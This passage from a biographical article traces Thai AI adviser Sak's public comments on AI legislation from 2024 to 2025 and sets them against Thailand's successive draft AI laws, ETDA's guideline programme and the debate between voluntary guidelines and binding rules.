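His biographies mention no personal award or royal decoration, and none can be confirmed from an awarding body or the *Royal Gazette*, where Thailand publishes royal decorations. He may still have received a decoration, because a single name is easy to miss in the *Gazette*'s long Thai-language lists.

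## What he has said about AI rules

Sak's published comments on AI law cover only about eight months. In November 2024 he said Thailand was four or five years away from a general AI law, and in June 2025 he said the country needed one. ETDA, the agency he advised, was drafting the law, so his own opinion is hard to separate from official policy.

### Late 2024: no hurry

Thailand had started drafting AI rules early. In late 2022, the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE), a policy office under the digital ministry, published a draft royal decree on businesses that use AI. ETDA followed with a draft act in 2023, but neither became law.

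Yoo, a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, asked Sak in Gwangju when Thailand would have a framework AI law. Sak answered "four or five years later", which would mean late 2028 or 2029. Yoo called this the first definite estimate from a senior official with direct knowledge. Sak said Thailand had been close to adopting a mostly regulatory law only months earlier. Because of tools such as ChatGPT, he said, the country had since come to see the benefits of AI as larger than it had thought, and it preferred pursuing them to regulating risks that had not yet emerged.

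Yoo also connected the change to the data centres that Microsoft, Huawei and others had just announced plans to build in Thailand. Sak welcomed them enthusiastically. He said Singapore lacked the land and energy for more, which made Thailand "a perfect location", and he expected them to improve Thais' skills, especially in languages. But he is not quoted as suggesting that investors had asked for lighter rules.

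He also spoke to the Bangkok Post for an article that probably dates from the last weeks of 2024, since it describes the AI Governance Center as two years old and gives dates for the UNESCO forum of June 2025. He said that AI offered "more benefits than risks" but needed careful use, and that "overregulating it could disrupt the ecosystem". He said a law might come "in the next few years", which sounds sooner than the estimate he gave Yoo but could include it. According to the article, existing laws on personal data, intellectual property and computer crime already covered some harms, and health regulators were considering their own rules.

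The Bangkok Post's report of his seminar talk from the same period lists the risks as bias, sensitive ethical contexts, privacy, security and copyright. An organisation can do something about all of these in its own use of AI. Sak does not appear to have spoken publicly, in Thai or English, about catastrophic risks such as people losing control of advanced AI. His argument for waiting was about everyday commercial and social risks, and does not indicate his view on catastrophic ones.

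### June 2025: a law is needed

ETDA returned to the subject on 2 May 2025, when it presented draft principles for a new AI law. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025) gives 9 June as the deadline for public comments. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 23 June, so ETDA may have extended the deadline.

On 28 June, Leesa-nguansuk reported Sak's view that Thailand had so far relied on soft law (guidelines with no legal penalty) and needed an AI law to deal efficiently with the technology's effects. The line above the article describes a law as "urgently needed", but the remarks attributed to him do not, so the urgency may be the newspaper's.

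He may have changed his mind about AI legislation, though he has never said so. In 2024 he predicted when a law would arrive, and in 2025 he said the country needed one. The two statements are compatible except on timing. Yoo reported him as saying that Thailand was unlikely to pursue legislation for four or five years, but ETDA was consulting on it six months later.

Government policy had changed. *New AI law wins government support* (Leesa-nguansuk and Tortermvasana, 2025) quotes the digital ministry's permanent secretary, Wisit Wisitsora-at, as saying that the government was ready to support the principles. He wanted all AI developers and service providers to work under the same rules, and said that the aim was not to hamper investment. An ETDA adviser would have found it hard to tell the same newspaper two weeks later that the law could wait until 2029.

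Sak also had a stake in the principles, because his centre stood to gain from them. They proposed no new regulator and gave the job of overseeing the law to the AI Governance Center, where he was an expert fellow. There is no evidence that this influenced him.

### How the drafts differ

The law itself had changed too. The table includes the draft act that ETDA published in 2026, after his last known statement.

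| Text | Published by | Risk classes | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 draft royal decree | ONDE | Prohibited, high-risk, general use | Regulates businesses that use AI, on the EU's model |
| 2023 draft act | ETDA | Prohibited, high-risk, general use | Promotes AI through supervised trials, data sharing and standards |
| 2025 draft principles | ETDA | Prohibited and high-risk, with regulators to draw up the lists | Puts duties on high-risk AI and removes some legal barriers |
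| 2026 draft act | ETDA | Prohibited, high-risk, licensed, and subject to transparency duties | Adds strict liability and powers to suspend or block services |

Yoo says the 2023 draft covered business registration and extra requirements for AI that needed strict supervision, while Tilleke & Gibbins describe it as a bill to build up the AI industry. It may have done both. Global Law Experts, a directory of lawyers, reports that unnamed critics found the 2022 and 2023 drafts too broad and burdensome.

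The 2025 principles let each industry's regulator decide which AI uses to ban and which to list as high-risk, on the grounds that regulators know the risks in their own industries best. The AI Governance Center would coordinate the regulators and cover any field without one. The EU's AI Act instead lists banned and high-risk uses in the law.

The financial regulator, for example, would decide whether software that scores loan applications was high-risk. If it was, the software company would have to run a recognised risk management system, such as one based on the standard ISO/IEC 42001, and report serious incidents. A foreign company would also need a legal representative in Thailand. The bank using the software would have to have people oversee it, keep logs, check the data the bank entered, and notify applicants whose interests the software might affect. ETDA was also considering giving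 applicants a right to have the decision explained and to contest it.

A company would not break the law merely by failing to follow the risk management standard, but it could be liable for a wrongful act if the failure led to harm. The authorities could order a company to withdraw prohibited or high-risk AI. If it refused, they could have platforms or internet providers block the service.

Other parts of the principles would have made AI easier to use. A company could test a system under a regulator's supervision, and reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project served the public interest. If it acted in good faith, it would not be penalized but would still have to compensate anyone it harmed. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which the transport ministry's existing regulations do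 not accommodate.

This was a more flexible law than the EU-style one that Thailand had put aside, and it partly addressed Sak's worry about overregulation. He has not said why his emphasis changed, but the most likely explanation is that ETDA had adopted a new policy, built around a law he could support, and he was explaining it.

### Four tiers and up to 50 guidelines

The law was only one part of ETDA's plan, which had four tiers. Leesa-nguansuk describes three, and The Thaiger, which retells the same article, supplies the fourth:

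- international: Thailand works with other countries and follows UNESCO's principles
- sectoral: regulators oversee AI in their own industries
- organisational: companies and agencies adopt practical tools and guidelines
- individual: people learn to use AI well

Of these, only the sectoral tier relies on bodies that can normally impose penalties. Sak worked mostly in the organisational tier, which already had the guideline for executives and another on generative AI. He told the Bangkok Post that ETDA planned "up to 50 guidelines or tools or checklists", including ones on buying AI, redesigning jobs and assessing an organisation's readiness.

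It is hard to tell how many of these exist. Yoo's article lists the procurement guideline among those that Thailand had "recently introduced" by November 2024, but the Bangkok Post reported at about the same time that ETDA was still working on it, and in June 2025 it was still among the planned documents. Tanaset's *Governance Meets Reality*, an August 2026 review of Thai technology policy, lists newer work, including a set of 12 toolkits for assessing AI's ethical impact and an exercise in which banks tested their defences against AI attacks.

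Fifty documents could also be a burden. A large bank can pay someone to work out which apply, but a small firm with one chatbot probably can't, and might do better with a two-page checklist.

The individual tier now includes work in schools. After a student used generative AI to alter a classmate's picture and circulated it, ETDA trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics, according to GovInsider. Training may help teachers prevent such cases or respond sensibly, but a remedy for the classmate would have to come from existing law or a new one.

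### Guidelines first, or binding rules?

Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of Thailand's securities regulator, has made the most detailed recent case for delaying strict AI legislation. In September 2026 PostToday reported his view that Thailand should set a framework but need not rush into a law like the EU's. His main concern is how to define AI, since a broad definition would burden harmless systems, such as those in games, and a narrow one would miss dangerous systems. He would study a law's likely effects before drafting it, and meanwhile use existing law against harms such as voice-cloning scams or hiring discrimination. He thinks Singapore's practical guidelines suit Thailand better because organisations can apply them and the state can revise them easily.

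Pochara Arayakarnkul, chief executive of the consultancy Bluebik, also raised the problem of defining AI, warning in 2025 that the definition's wording could have significant implications because industries use AI so differently. The 2025 principles would have reduced the problem by letting each regulator name the uses that concern it, although the law would still have to define AI.

Existing law is a weaker answer because it mostly works after someone has been hurt and can show who was responsible. A job applicant whom a program has unfairly rejected may never learn that a program was involved, and so wouldn't know to complain. A legal duty to notify people and keep records would address this, but employers have little reason to do either voluntarily.

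The best argument for binding rules is that guidelines appeal most to organisations that are already careful, and few Thai organisations had built AI ethics into their operations by 2024. Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, chief executive of the computing company SIAM.AI Cloud, supported a law to prevent misuse and enforce responsible practice. Wisit's point about common rules also supports binding rules, because under voluntary guidelines a careful company bears costs that a careless competitor avoids. In August 2026 The Active, a policy news site run by the broadcaster Thai PBS, reported that a national human rights assembly was preparing to push for the AI bill as a way to assess risks and establish who is responsible.

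ETDA received comments on the 2025 principles from 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. The Thaiger reports broad support for the principles' balance, but also doubts about whether the industry regulators were ready to supervise AI. A regulator without technical staff might list too few uses as high-risk, or copy another country's list.

Touchapon Kraisingkorn, head of AI Labs at the software company Amity, suggested making the task easier by defining high-risk AI with measurable criteria, such as the number of users and the potential damage, and giving smaller companies lighter duties. He also proposed certified AI auditors and a public portal for reporting incidents. The auditors would make up for some of the regulators' lack of staff, provided that companies could not choose a lenient one.

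The two sides partly agree, since Pachara also wants stricter standards for riskier systems. Guidelines are probably enough for most uses, but the case for binding duties is stronger in lending or hiring, where other people bear the organisation's risk.

### How his forecast has held up

The government has since made its support for data centres conditional on some of the benefits Sak expected from them. In February 2026 the Board of Investment, which grants tax breaks to investors, began requiring data-centre projects to train Thai workers and support local suppliers before they could claim a corporate tax exemption, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. In November the cabinet approved minimum standards for the centres' water use, power use and location, Xinhua reported in *Thailand sets data center rules to balance investment, resource use* (2026).

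The AI law has progressed more slowly than ETDA planned but faster than Sak predicted. ETDA had hoped to put the 2025 draft before the cabinet by the end of July 2025. Instead, it published a new draft act in July 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dates the release to 2 July, but Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) and most other accounts give 9 July. The consultation ended on 14 August.

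The new draft is tougher than the 2025 principles. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it would require licences for some AI and impose strict liability, which can make a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. Suppliers to government agencies might have to keep data in Thailand. ETDA could suspend or block a service, and government bodies would have to list their AI systems in a public register, as Tanaset reports. Rajah & Tann Asia see the draft as a shift towards the EU's model, which ETDA had moved away from a year earlier. Sak does not appear to have commented on the draft, so it is unclear whether he would consider it overregulation.

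The cabinet had probably not approved the bill by 20 October 2026, when it reviewed 39 bills it had already approved. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ 'ร่างกฎหมาย' 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) lists all five that were with the Council of State, the government's legal drafting office, and none concerns AI. It lists only some of the 32 bills in parliament, but the AI bill is unlikely to have reached parliament by then because its consultation closed only in mid-August.

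Sak's forecast of a law in late 2028 or 2029 could therefore still prove right. The bill needs the approval of the cabinet and both houses of parliament, and ETDA has already missed one target by more than a year. He was wrong only in expecting Thailand not to take up the subject until then.

Mandatory rules for government agencies are also late. The Bangkok Post gave 2025 as the date for them but did not attribute that date to Sak, so the delay should not count against him. Tanaset reports that a national committee chaired by the digital minister has since approved the guideline for executives, though there is no public confirmation that it has become compulsory.
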